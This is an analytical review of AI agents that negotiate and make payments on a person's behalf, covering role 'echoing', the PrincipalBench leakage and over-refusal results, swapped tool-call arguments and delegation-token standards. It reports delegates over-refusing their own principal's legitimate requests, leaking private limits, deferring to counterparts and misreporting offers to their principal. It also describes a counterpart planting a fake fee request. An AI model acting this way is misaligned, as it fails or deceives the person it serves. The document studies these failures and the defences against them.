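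D has to tell Ana and C apart as well as recognise its own messages. Li and colleagues found that changing a message's label from user to system affected the models' predictions only somewhat more than changing an ordinary word, and they didn't test tool messages. An offer from the dealership and a balance from Ana's bank would have the same tool label, even if that label worked perfectly. Wu and colleagues suggest dividing data into finer categories, each with its own source vector, which could distinguish the two if the software can identify where each came from.

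## Principals, delegates and counterparts in agent conversations

When D negotiates with C, most of the new text D reads comes from C. Developers designed chat templates for one assistant serving one person, so the software usually labels D's own messages "assistant" and C's messages "user". Ana has no label of her own, and her wishes appear only in the system message, in a briefing from before the talks began. But D's model has been trained to help whoever is labelled "user". Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, describe this habit as helping whoever you are talking to, and argue that it is the wrong objective for a delegate.

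The labels also depend on whose prompt they appear in. In C's prompt, C's messages are "assistant" and D's are "user". If a program copied D's transcript into C's prompt without relabelling it, C would mistake D's offers for its own. Correct slot labelling prevents this error, but "user" could still mean either Ana or the other side.

### Echoing

In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when two language models negotiate in this way. They use "echoing" to mean a failure in which one party drops its assigned identity and speaks like the other. In one conversation, Gemini-2.5-Pro was a customer's delegate, booking a hotel room. After the hotel's program confirmed the reservation, Gemini confirmed it back and added, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!"

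Researchers at Salesforce set up negotiations over hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies. Each party had its own instructions, tools and scoring rule, and the parties shared only the messages they exchanged. The hotel customer's delegate, for example, lost a point for every dollar over its $150 budget. The researchers paired 22 customer models, counting different reasoning settings separately, with three seller models, which gave 66 configurations and more than 2,500 conversations.

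They summarise the echoing rates as 5 to 70%, depending on the model and the domain. Some of the detailed results fall slightly outside that range:

| Customer's model | Conversations with echoing |
|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 64–73%, depending on the domain |
| GPT-4o | 58% for cars, 25% for hotels, 17% for supplies |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13%, depending on the domain |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% on average |
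| GPT-5 | 2–10%, depending on the domain |

Echoing occurred in 32.8% of conversations with models that reason in writing before they answer, compared with 37.7% for other models. Increasing the reasoning effort barely changed the rate, which varied by no more than 0.2 percentage points across low, medium and high effort.

Stronger instructions didn't solve the problem either. Even when the prompt stated that the delegate represented only the customer and wasn't responsible for the hotel's revenue, which was the strongest version, Gemini-2.5-Flash echoed in about two thirds of conversations. But the prompts themselves may have caused some confusion. The basic version began "You are a customer agent", which is close to "customer service agent", someone who would work for the hotel. The strongest version merged the principal with the delegate by describing the room as "for yourself", while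 the instructions below it described a booking on behalf of a human.

Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, in conversations that lasted an average of 9.6 turns. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that the model loses track of its instructions as the conversation gets longer. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews similar findings, including one that models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds, perhaps because the system message received less attention as other text accumulated. However, the parties are also closing the deal at turn eight of ten, and confirming a booking is the seller's job. The customer's delegate may be imitating the confirmation it has just read, which could happen just as easily in a short conversation.

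The researchers looked for echoing only in the 93.2% of conversations that ended in a deal, so the study can't show whether echoing makes deals less likely. It does show that a company would miss echoing if it checked only whether its delegates close deals.

#### The judge

GPT-4o scored each complete conversation using a description of the two roles and a list of warning signs, such as a customer's delegate saying "Our hotel offers". It recorded whether either party had echoed, which one, and in which message the echoing started.

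To check these verdicts, AI researchers reviewed 150 conversations without seeing how GPT-4o had judged them. GPT-4o had flagged about half. The researchers agreed with it 91.1% of the time. They confirmed 86.7% of its positive verdicts, and GPT-4o had flagged 95.1% of the cases they identified. No whole number out of 150 rounds to 91.1%, but all three percentages fit a sample of 90 conversations, so they may come from a subset.

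The reviewers worked from the same instructions as GPT-4o, so their agreement with it shows that it applied the definition much as people would. Changing the judge model made a larger difference. On the same sample, GPT-4o labeled 28.0% of conversations as echoing, an open OpenAI model 38.3%, Claude Haiku 40.9% and GPT-4.1 46.2%. The paper's conclusion that its findings are robust to the choice of judge is fair for the claim that echoing is common, but the exact rates depend heavily on which model is the judge.

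#### Two remedies

The more successful remedy required the delegate to fill in two fields for each reply, one with a short description of its role and one with the message. The software passed on only the message. Echoing fell to 9%, but this figure covers only the GPT and Claude Sonnet models. The researchers left out the Gemini models, some of which had the highest rates, because of technical problems. Some GPT models were also already below 10% in some domains, so comparing 9% with the overall average exaggerates the benefit.

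The other remedy, in which the software added a reminder of the delegate's identity to the delegate's own last message every few turns, backfired. The delegates began to imitate the reminders. One told the hotel's program that its reservation was confirmed, offered further help, and then printed the reminder that it was a customer agent. Evidently, a delegate can state its role correctly and play the other role in the same message.

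### Relabelling the conversation

Researchers ran into this problem before anyone used language models to negotiate. Shekkizhar and colleagues note that CAMEL, a 2023 system in which two models converse in assigned roles, had trouble with *role-flipping*, in which a model takes over its partner's role. In *Under the Surface*, Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024) checked simulated conversations between language models for role-flipping and other flaws.

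Related problems persist in newer models, especially when they have to play the person being served. *ISE* (2026), a method for generating training conversations, includes an instruction for the simulated user to remain the one who provides information, because models otherwise tend to behave like assistants. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Qwen3.5-9B's activations that represents the difference between the user and assistant roles. They had the model reflect on real conversations from each perspective and averaged the difference between the two sets of activations. They then asked the model to write requests, without telling it to act as a user. Shifting its activations towards the user side raised the requests' score for sounding like a real user from 1.51 to 3.76 on a five-point scale, and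 shifting them the other way lowered it to 1.05. In longer simulated conversations, the model's activations drifted away from the user side.

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, changed the labels instead of the model. Their software stores each message with the name of its sender and relabels the whole history before each turn. If φ_D is the labelling in D's prompt and φ_C the labelling in C's, then

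φ_D(D) = self, φ_D(C) = partner
φ_C(C) = self, φ_C(D) = partner

They compared this method with an ordinary labelled history, using GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus. Human reviewers found no echoing under this method. Since it doesn't alter the wording of past messages, the result suggests that labels alone can make a large difference. But the comparison isn't exact, because each version generated its own conversations and the texts soon diverged.

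The label "partner" still doesn't show whether it refers to the principal or the counterpart. Luo and Laban's notation allows a separate label for each partner, so D could have one for Ana and another for C. D would still need information from outside the transcript to interpret each label.

A system can also learn its roles and assign them while it runs. *ExRole* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this for teams of language models that search documents to answer questions. It groups similar behaviour from earlier team conversations and turns each group into a role. At run time, it binds each role to a team member, a written instruction and a marker in the text. Every token after a marker belongs to that marker's role until the next marker.

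On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several documents, the teams answered 31.5% of questions exactly right, compared with 20.0% for teams without roles and 16.5% for a single model. They also did better than teams whose learned roles the researchers had shuffled, so the benefit came partly from giving each role to the right member. But these roles divide work among members who share a goal, so none of them is a counterpart. A marker that identifies one member as the searcher also doesn't specify whose interests that member serves.

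### PrincipalBench

Echoing is only one way to fail a principal. Li and Shi built a test called PrincipalBench around three roles, which correspond to principal, delegate and counterpart. Its 75 items fall into six groups, or *cells*. In Ana's purchase, the failures could look like this:

| Cell | Example |
|---|---|
| Leakage | D tells C that Ana would pay $15,000 |
| Capitulation | D raises its offer because C threatens to end the talks |
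| Posture | D gives C the impression that Ana is in a hurry |
| Authoring | D puts Ana's limit in an email that it drafts to the dealership |
| Moderation | D reveals a secret that belongs to someone other than Ana |
| Sanity | D refuses to summarise Ana's own notes for her |

The last cell is there because a delegate that refuses everything would pass the other five.

Each item gives the delegate a briefing with private facts, and another language model plays the counterpart and tries to extract those facts or win concessions. Li and Shi ran 13 models on 36 of the items under three conditions: without loyalty instructions, with seven loyalty rules, and with the rules plus a tag that identifies the reader. A program searched the conversations for the private facts, and a language model judged whether the delegate had harmed its principal, including by refusing a legitimate request.

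Nine models each harmed the principal in at most 19.5% of cases. Li and Shi call them *selective* because they declined the counterpart's probing questions and usually carried out legitimate requests. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B had harm rates of 53.6%, 71.1% and 75.3%, almost entirely because they refused too much. GLM-4.6 was in between at 46.0%. The over-refusing models wrongly refused in 67% of cases and leaked in 3%, while the selective models wrongly refused in 14% and leaked in 12%. GPT-5 also had some of the lowest echoing rates in the Salesforce study, so a model can stay in its role and still be of little use to its principal.

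The loyalty rules had less effect than the abstract suggests. The abstract attributes Claude Sonnet's 19.4% harm rate to the rules, but the rate was 19% without them. The nine selective models in the paper's table averaged 15.4% without the rules, 15.6% with them and 14.7% with the rules and the tag. These numbers come from a single run, but they are consistent with Li and Shi's statistical test, which found no effect of the rules within this group. The rules made things worse in the over-refusing group.

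Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that handle phone disputes for customers, and the paper names its product as an example of the agents in question. The company therefore has a commercial interest in the problem and the remedies. The three judges' perfect agreement on 60 conversations is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Li and Shi chose conversations with clear verdicts. On the borderline outputs of a small model they had trained, agreement between two judges was 0.08, barely better than chance.

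### Leaking and over-refusing

Li and Shi's main theoretical claim is that the trade-off between leaking and over-refusing is a structural limit. They tried to overcome it by training small models to imitate a larger one, by using reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for good outputs), and by adding more data. None of these methods brought the rates of leaking and over-refusing both close to zero.

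A simple model shows how such a trade-off could come from poor role binding. Suppose D can't tell who is asking for Ana's limit, and reveals it with probability p. It then leaks the limit to C with probability p and refuses Ana with probability 1 − p, so lowering one error rate raises the other by the same amount. But if D identifies the asker correctly 90% of the time and acts accordingly, both error rates are 10%, and more accurate identification would lower both further. The benchmark doesn't test the same request from both parties, so its results can't show how much of the trade-off comes from poor role binding.

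Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, provide evidence that training can reduce both errors. They trained small models against another language model that plays an opponent. The opponent sees the conversation but not the principal's private information, and has to guess that information from the delegate's reply. The leakage score is

L = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

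Here wᵢ is the importance of secret i, from 1 to 3, and sᵢ is how fully the opponent recovered it, from 0 to 1. Suppose Ana's price limit has weight 3 and her preferred delivery date has weight 1. If D's reply reveals the limit completely and a third of the information about the date, L is (3 × 1 + 1 × 0.33) / 4, or about 0.83. The training reward is the delegate's usefulness to the principal minus half of L, so a delegate that only stays silent earns little.

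Llama-3.1-8B's average leakage score fell from 37.0% to 5.6% after training, and its usefulness score rose from 58.1% to 62.8%. Without special training, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked 11.3% and GPT-5.5 leaked 19.3%. When the researchers removed the opponent's guessing step and compared replies directly with a list of secrets, leakage in another model was 22.6 percentage points higher, which suggests that a delegate learns more from what the other side can infer than from a list of forbidden facts.

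Huang and colleagues also trained and tested models on financial advice, shopping and similar decisions in which someone had planted misleading information, such as fabricated endorsements. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the right option in 87.9% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 84.1%. Training improved Llama-3.1-8B from 58.6% to 71.3%. Protecting a principal thus involves controlling the information an agent takes in as well as the information it gives out.

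They then ran one of their trained models on PrincipalBench. The table compares it with the small models that Li and Shi had trained by imitation, in repeated rounds:

| Model | Leaked | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Shi, Qwen3-8B, round 1 | 12.0% | 29.6% |
| Li and Shi, Llama-3.1-8B, round 2 | 8.3% | 18.5% |
| Li and Shi, Llama-3.1-8B, round 3 | 6.5% | 13.9% |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 10.2% | 11.1% |

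Huang and colleagues' model did better on both measures than the Qwen model, despite being half its size. It didn't beat the Llama model on both, so there is still a trade-off between the best results. But the Llama model improved on both measures between rounds 2 and 3, so the trade-off looks like a limit of the methods Li and Shi tried rather than a fixed property of the task.

### Does the delegate confuse the roles or defer?

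D may accept C's price too quickly for at least two reasons. In *role confusion*, D has the wrong role assignment and treats C as its principal or itself as the seller. In *deference*, D correctly identifies Ana as its principal but gives in to C anyway, perhaps because its training rewarded pleasing whoever was speaking. Better labels could fix role confusion, but they wouldn't fix deference, because D already has the roles right.

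An experiment could separate the two by swapping the roles while keeping the text of the negotiation the same. Suppose the buyer's last offer was $13,000, the dealership's last price was $14,800, and the transcript ends with a notice that either side could answer, such as "The listing closes in ten minutes". D writes the next message once as the buyer's delegate and once as the dealership's, with only its briefing and the message labels changed.

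| Hypothesis | D acts for the buyer | D acts for the dealership |
|---|---|---|
| D knows the roles and is loyal | Speaks as the buyer, stays near $13,000 | Speaks as the seller, stays near $14,800 |
| D knows the roles but defers | Speaks as the buyer, accepts $14,800 | Speaks as the seller, accepts $13,000 |
| D takes the other side's role | Speaks as the seller, asks for $14,800 | Speaks as the buyer, offers $13,000 |
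| D ignores its assignment | Writes the same kind of message in both cases | Writes the same kind of message in both cases |

The price alone can't distinguish deference from a complete role swap, because both would produce $14,800 in the first case and $13,000 in the second. The experiment also needs to record which side D speaks for. An action unrelated to pleasing C, such as filling in the names of buyer and seller on the contract, would be even more informative. A deferential delegate would still put the names in the right places, even on a bad deal.

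None of the studies ran this experiment, but several of their results bear on it.

In the echoing transcripts, the customer's delegate speaks as the seller, which looks like confusion. In some of their written reasoning, the models also call the counterpart "the user". Gemini-2.5-Pro, for example, attributed the customer's requirements to "the user" and then planned to give "the user" those same details, as if the customer and the hotel were one party. But in another case, OpenAI's o3 correctly described itself in its reasoning as a customer agent, then wrote a supplier's sales proposal. The researchers chose these examples for illustration, and they warn that such reasoning may rationalise a decision the model has already made.

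Echoing doesn't always mean conceding, either. In one car negotiation, the dealer's program offered a Toyota for $35,500 and a backup camera for another $500. The customer's delegate answered as if it were the dealer, offering to include the camera for a total of $35,000. The dealer's program accepted, so the delegate's mistake saved its principal $1,000. The delegate may have both mistaken its role and been deferential, taking the seller's part and then making a concession to the buyer.

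Shekkizhar and colleagues also found that customers' delegates echoed more than sellers' did. This fits the fourth row of the table, because a model that reverts to acting like a helpful assistant will sound like a seller whichever role it is assigned. But they used 22 customer models, including the ones that echoed most, and only three seller models, which they describe as low-echoing. A fair comparison would assign the same models to both roles equally often.

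The best evidence that confusion can affect what a delegate does comes from the tag in PrincipalBench. The loyalty rules describe the other party as an adversarial stranger, and delegates sometimes applied this description to their own principal. In a test of 12 such requests, delegates refused nine without the tag and three when it identified the reader as the principal. Li and Shi report that the tag worked even when the counterpart tried to fake it. However, the tag also explained that the secrecy rules applied only to third parties and told the delegate to produce the requested document in full. Some of the improvement may come from this added text, and testing a tag that only named the reader would show how much.

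Other results suggest a cause other than confusion. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave negotiating models information about what the other side wanted. The models represented these preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but didn't reliably get better deals as a result. They often made offers that suited the counterpart without asking for something valuable in return. A model can do this even when it correctly represents who wants what. It may be deferential, or it may just negotiate poorly, a third possible cause and one that better labels wouldn't fix.

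Ana's absence from the conversation may matter less than it seems. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight recent models, some with a simulated principal whom the delegate could consult on a private channel. Delegates with an active principal earned 13.7% more on average. The gain disappeared when the principal only sent neutral messages such as "I'll leave it to you", so it came from the principal's advice rather than their presence. Active principals also created a problem, because in 14.3% of games the delegate behaved badly towards its own principal, for example by misreporting an offer. Neither confusion with the counterpart nor deference to it clearly explains this behaviour.

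The two explanations may also be hard to separate inside the model. Jeong and colleagues found that the direction from the assistant role to the user role points away from traits such as "accommodating" and "cooperative", although the similarities were modest. If D shifts from the buyer role to the assistant role, it may become more accommodating as part of the same change. Using role probes, Ye and colleagues also found that a text's style can outweigh its label in the model's activations. If C writes like a typical user, D might treat C as the person to help even when the label is right. Researchers who run the swap experiment should therefore also vary C's style while keeping its offers the same.

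## Tool arguments and records of delegated authority

Once Ana and the dealership have agreed on $14,000, D has to pay with a tool call. Suppose the bank's tool is transfer(from_account, to_account, amount), Ana's account is A-100 and the dealership's is C-200. The correct call is

{"from_account": "A-100", "to_account": "C-200", "amount": 14000}

The fields have names, so D can list them in any order without changing the payment. But it can still put the account numbers in the wrong fields:

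{"from_account": "C-200", "to_account": "A-100", "amount": 14000}

Software usually checks a call against a *schema*, a list of the tool's fields and the type of value each one takes. Both account fields take a string (a piece of text), so the second call passes just as the first does. The check therefore misses the difference between the calls, although the format itself preserves that difference and so isn't permutation ambiguous.

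Tools often have several fields of the same type. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) uses an email tool whose recipient, subject and message are all required strings. A simple email format check would catch a message in the recipient field, but a similar check would not catch two swapped account numbers, because they have the same format.

Type checks do catch cruder mistakes. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a managing agent passed a set of named values to a field that expected a string, and validation flagged the mismatch.

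### Checks that could catch a swap

The bank could define separate types for Ana's own accounts and for payees. The schema would list the values each field accepts, such as A-100 for from_account and C-200 for to_account. The bank could also apply an ownership rule, under which a delegate can take money only from its principal's accounts. D acts for Ana, so the bank would refuse to take $14,000 from C-200. Any real bank has a rule like this, so the swapped call above is more inconvenient than dangerous.

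Swaps between two accounts with the same owner are harder to catch. Suppose Ana first asks D to move the money from her savings account, A-101, to A-100, which she also owns. Either account is a sensible destination. If D swaps them and A-100 has enough money, the transfer goes through in the wrong direction.

It would help here to show a confirmation in words, such as "Move $14,000 from your current account to your savings account?" The software should generate this sentence from the fields of the call, because a sentence written by D's model may describe the payment D intended instead of the one in the call.

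| Check | Ana's account swapped with the dealership's | Ana's two accounts swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Schema with two string fields | Passes | Passes |
| Separate types for own accounts and payees | Caught | Passes if her accounts are also allowed as payees |
| Ownership rule for from_account | Caught | Passes |
| Confirmation generated from the call | Caught if Ana reads it carefully | Caught if Ana reads it carefully |

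Some developers enforce the schema as the model writes, using *constrained decoding*, which gives zero probability to any token that would break the schema. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues used this method to eliminate illegal addresses and arguments from calls to web services (*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, 2026). The models' average correctness on artificial tasks also rose by 209% or 143%, depending on how much of the call the researchers had filled in.

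*HobbyLM* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for a small model. Its constraints covered the names of tools and arguments but not the values. Invented arguments fell from 3.8% to zero, but the share of exactly correct calls didn't change. The remaining errors were legal calls with the wrong tool or a value in the wrong format, such as "us" for "US". Constraints help models that often write illegal calls, but they don't prevent a swap of A-100 and A-101, because the swapped call is also legal.

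### What studies of tool errors count

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) collects more than 60 categories of error from 27 papers on the failures of AI agents, and compares two classifications of tool-call errors. *ToolScan* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) has seven categories: too few calls, repeated calls, invented function names, invalid formats, wrong argument names, wrong argument types and wrong argument values. *A Framework for Testing and Adapting REST APIs as LLM Tools* (Bandlamudi, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) has four, which cover the choice of tool, missing or invented inputs, execution and the reading of outputs.

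Neither has a category for swaps. In ToolScan, a swap would count as a wrong argument value. ToolScan's software checks a call's format, function name, argument names and argument types before running it, and a transfer with swapped arguments would pass all four checks.

*ToolCritic* (2025), *Gecko* (2026), Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, and Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, also have broad categories that would include swaps:

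| Study | Category that would include a swap | Other errors in the category |
|---|---|---|
| Kokane and colleagues | Incorrect argument value | A joke about the workplace instead of food |
| *ToolCritic* | Required argument error | A bus search from Tacoma instead of Seattle |
| Xiong and colleagues | Task deviation | The wrong region, time or ID |
| *Gecko* | Semantic error | An implausible value or the wrong level of detail |
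| Liu and colleagues | Execution error | Any other value with the wrong meaning |

The most useful figures for recent models come from *PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on requests in Chinese. The models made argument errors in 17 to 21% of the requests that required a tool. Errors about dates and times affected 8.0 to 10.4% of these requests, missing arguments 3.7 to 5.8%, and other wrong values 3.7 to 5.4%. Swapped accounts would count as other wrong values, so they could have affected at most 5.4% of these requests for any model, and probably far fewer. Swapped start and end dates would count as time errors. These limits may not apply to a payment agent, because many of the tools in the test may not have had two fields whose values could be swapped.

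In *Agent Seer* (2026), 223 of 360 argument failures (62%) mainly involved inaccurate values. Names and types together accounted for only 42 (12%), so a schema check targets the less common problems. In tasks that take several calls, models also often use a value before they have obtained it. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025) attributes over 66% of every model's failures to this mistake. D would make this mistake if it paid the dealership before looking up the account number.

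A study of whether agents act on the wrong target can still miss swapped roles. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Babu and Indukuri, 2026) tested agents on 60 tasks with instructions such as "email Alex about the launch", which could fit more than one person or document. Agents that acted directly always chose the right tool but acted on the wrong entity in 24 to 26% of runs. Agents that had to identify each entity first made no such errors in this small test, but they completed fewer tasks because they often stopped to ask.

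Babu and Indukuri use "binding" to mean linking a phrase to an entity. D could correctly link "my account" to A-100 and "the dealership's account" to C-200, but then put each account in the other's field. They represent an action by its tool, its set of linked entities and its other arguments. Taken literally, this notation is permutation ambiguous because it represents the correct and swapped transfers identically, so both would count as successes. Their proposed check before execution would also miss the swap, because it compares only the entities' types with what the tool requires.

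No public benchmark seems to isolate swapped arguments, although a specialised one may have been overlooked. Bandlamudi and colleagues' method could be used to build one. They start with a set of arguments for a tool, have a language model turn it into an ordinary request, and check whether an agent given that request reproduces the original arguments. A swap test could use pairs of argument sets that differ only in which account pays and which receives. Each set would need several wordings, including some that name the payee first, such as "C-200 should get $14,000 from A-100". The score would be the share of the agent's calls that exactly match the other set in the pair.

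### Swapped arguments in ordinary code

Programmers also swap arguments by mistake. DeepBugs, a tool that Michael Pradel and Koushik Sen published in 2018, learned to find these errors by training on ordinary JavaScript code and on copies with the arguments swapped. It relied on the names in the code, since a variable called "height" is suspicious where a width belongs. *Out of Sight, Out of Place* (2020) compared names and also used statistics from a large body of code. It found 154 swapped arguments in 417 million lines of C and C++, or about one in every 2.7 million lines.

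That rate doesn't show how often an agent would swap arguments, because published code has often been tested and reviewed, whereas an agent's call may run immediately. The same detectors would also struggle with D's call, because "A-100" and "C-200" don't indicate who pays. D could instead write "ana_current" and "dealership_sales" and let the software substitute the numbers, which would give a detector names to compare.

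*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone et al., 2023) tested whether language models notice when the meanings of two names are swapped. The prompts contained Python code that swapped two built-in functions, such as "len" and "print". The models usually continued the code as if the names still had their normal meanings, and larger models often did worse. Current models may do better.

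In 2025, Xiong and colleagues swapped the descriptions of two parameters in a tool's documentation but left the names alone. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate of task deviation, measured against its behaviour with the original documentation, was 21.5%, compared with 20.7% when they changed only the order of the descriptions. The model therefore seems to have followed the names and mostly ignored the swapped descriptions. This result comes from one old model, but it suggests that developers shouldn't rely on a careful description to make up for a misleading field name.

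### Whose authority a call uses

A transfer with every account in the right field can still be unauthorised. Suppose C writes to D, "Please send the $500 preparation fee to C-200." If D complies, its call is identical to the one it would make if Ana had requested the payment. The call has no field for who requested the payment, and the bank sees only that D has access to Ana's account.

Norm Hardy described this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler had permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could choose a file for its debugging output. One user chose the system's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to change that file, so the request succeeded only because the compiler used its own. Hardy's solution was to pass the permission along with the file name, so that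 a request carries only the authority of whoever makes it.

D is such a deputy whenever it uses Ana's access to do what C wants. The remedy is hard to apply to a language model because Ana's instructions and C's messages are in the same prompt, and the model may not keep track of who wrote what.

### Subjects, actors and chains of delegation

A server can record whose authority a program is using. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a standard published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in 2020, sets out a format for this. It concerns *access tokens*, which are credentials that software presents with a request. An access token is often a signed record that the server can verify, and is unrelated to a language model's tokens. The *subject* is the party whose authority the request uses, and the *actor* is the party using it. When D acts for Ana, Ana is the subject and D is the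 actor.

Suppose Ana allows D to spend up to $15,000, and D has a sub-agent, E, pay a deposit of up to $500. The record for E is

{"sub": "Ana", "act": {"sub": "E", "act": {"sub": "D"}}}

The outer "act" names the current actor, E, and the inner one names the earlier actor, D. The standard tells servers to base their decisions on the subject and the current actor and to treat earlier actors as information only. If the bank looks up a spending limit for the current actor, mistakes in the record have these effects:

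| Record | Meaning | What the bank allows |
|---|---|---|
| Subject Ana, actor E, earlier actor D | E acts for Ana, through D | Payments up to $500 |
| Subject Ana, actor D, earlier actor E | D acts for Ana, through E | Payments up to $15,000 |
| Subject E, actor Ana, earlier actor D | Ana acts for E, through D | Whatever E's own authority covers |
| Subject Ana, no actor | Ana acts for herself | Anything Ana could do |
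| Ana, D and E in no fixed order | Any of six chains | Depends on how the bank fills in the roles |

The second row swaps the roles, which gives E thirty times its proper limit. The third could be worse if E belongs to a payment company and has access to other customers' accounts, because Ana would have that access too. The fourth row reduces the chain to a single name. The standard calls this *impersonation* because the bank can't tell E from Ana.

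The software that requests such a record sends two existing tokens, one in a field for the subject and one in a field for the actor. Both can have the same type, so this request has the same weakness as the transfer. An optional "may_act" claim in Ana's token helps by identifying D as allowed to act for her. If D's software swaps the two tokens, the server will check D's token for permission for Ana to act for D, and won't find it.

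### Two drafts on agents and authority

Some agent systems need more roles than subject and actor. Bu (2026) distinguishes nine in *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols*, including the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, the running agent, the delegator and the delegatee. In Ana's chain, E's delegator is D, but the person E acts for is Ana. A record with a single "principal" field could name only one of them, and two developers might choose differently.

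The document is an Internet-Draft dated 17 August 2026 and expiring in February 2027, submitted by one person and without formal standing in the IETF. It calls for designers to specify, for every claim about authority, which field carries it, who verifies it, what it applies to, how recent it must be and what happens if verification fails. It doesn't define a new access token or protocol. Bu warns that two programs can agree on a field's name and still disagree about who verifies it, a problem related to slot labelling.

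Bu's nine roles do not include a separate one for a counterpart. A record could therefore describe the whole chain from Ana to E correctly without showing that C is on the other side of the deal.

Bucci and Lu's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* sets out principles for an authorisation framework for agents but doesn't specify a format. It is an undated early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, and its abstract is still a placeholder. One principle is *attenuation*, which means that a delegate should receive only part of the delegator's authority. Ana's limit of $15,000 and D's limit of $500 for E are examples. These limits should be passed along with the delegation, and an auditor should be able to reconstruct the chain of delegations afterwards. A server should refuse any action that it can't confirm is authorised.

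Bucci and Lu also want servers to check authority at the time of each action, because a delegation may have ended since the session began. If Ana cancels D's authority, E should lose its authority too. Bucci and Lu accept that a cancellation and a payment can happen at the same moment, so a framework also needs a rule for payments already in progress.

### What the records leave to the model

A signed access token helps protect Ana because the bank can enforce the limit even if D's language model has mixed up everyone in the negotiation. If the server has recorded the chain correctly, E can't raise its limit by claiming to be D, and C can't become Ana's delegate by writing that it is one.

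The model still decides what to do within those limits. Even with a valid token, it can pay C an invented $500 fee or swap Ana's two accounts. If D also works for Ben, the model or the software around it must choose between two valid tokens. Attaching Ben's token to Ana's purchase is cross-pairing, and the bank would charge Ben for her car. Similarly, Bu points out that a record of an agent's tool call doesn't show that the agent had permission to make it.

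More specific permissions would leave the model less to decide. Suppose Ana confirms a record that allows one payment of up to $15,000 from A-100 to C-200 for the car. The bank can compare D's call with that record and refuse a call that swaps the accounts, makes a second payment or pays someone else. But if D's model fills in the record and Ana approves it without reading it, the same swap can appear in both the record and the call.
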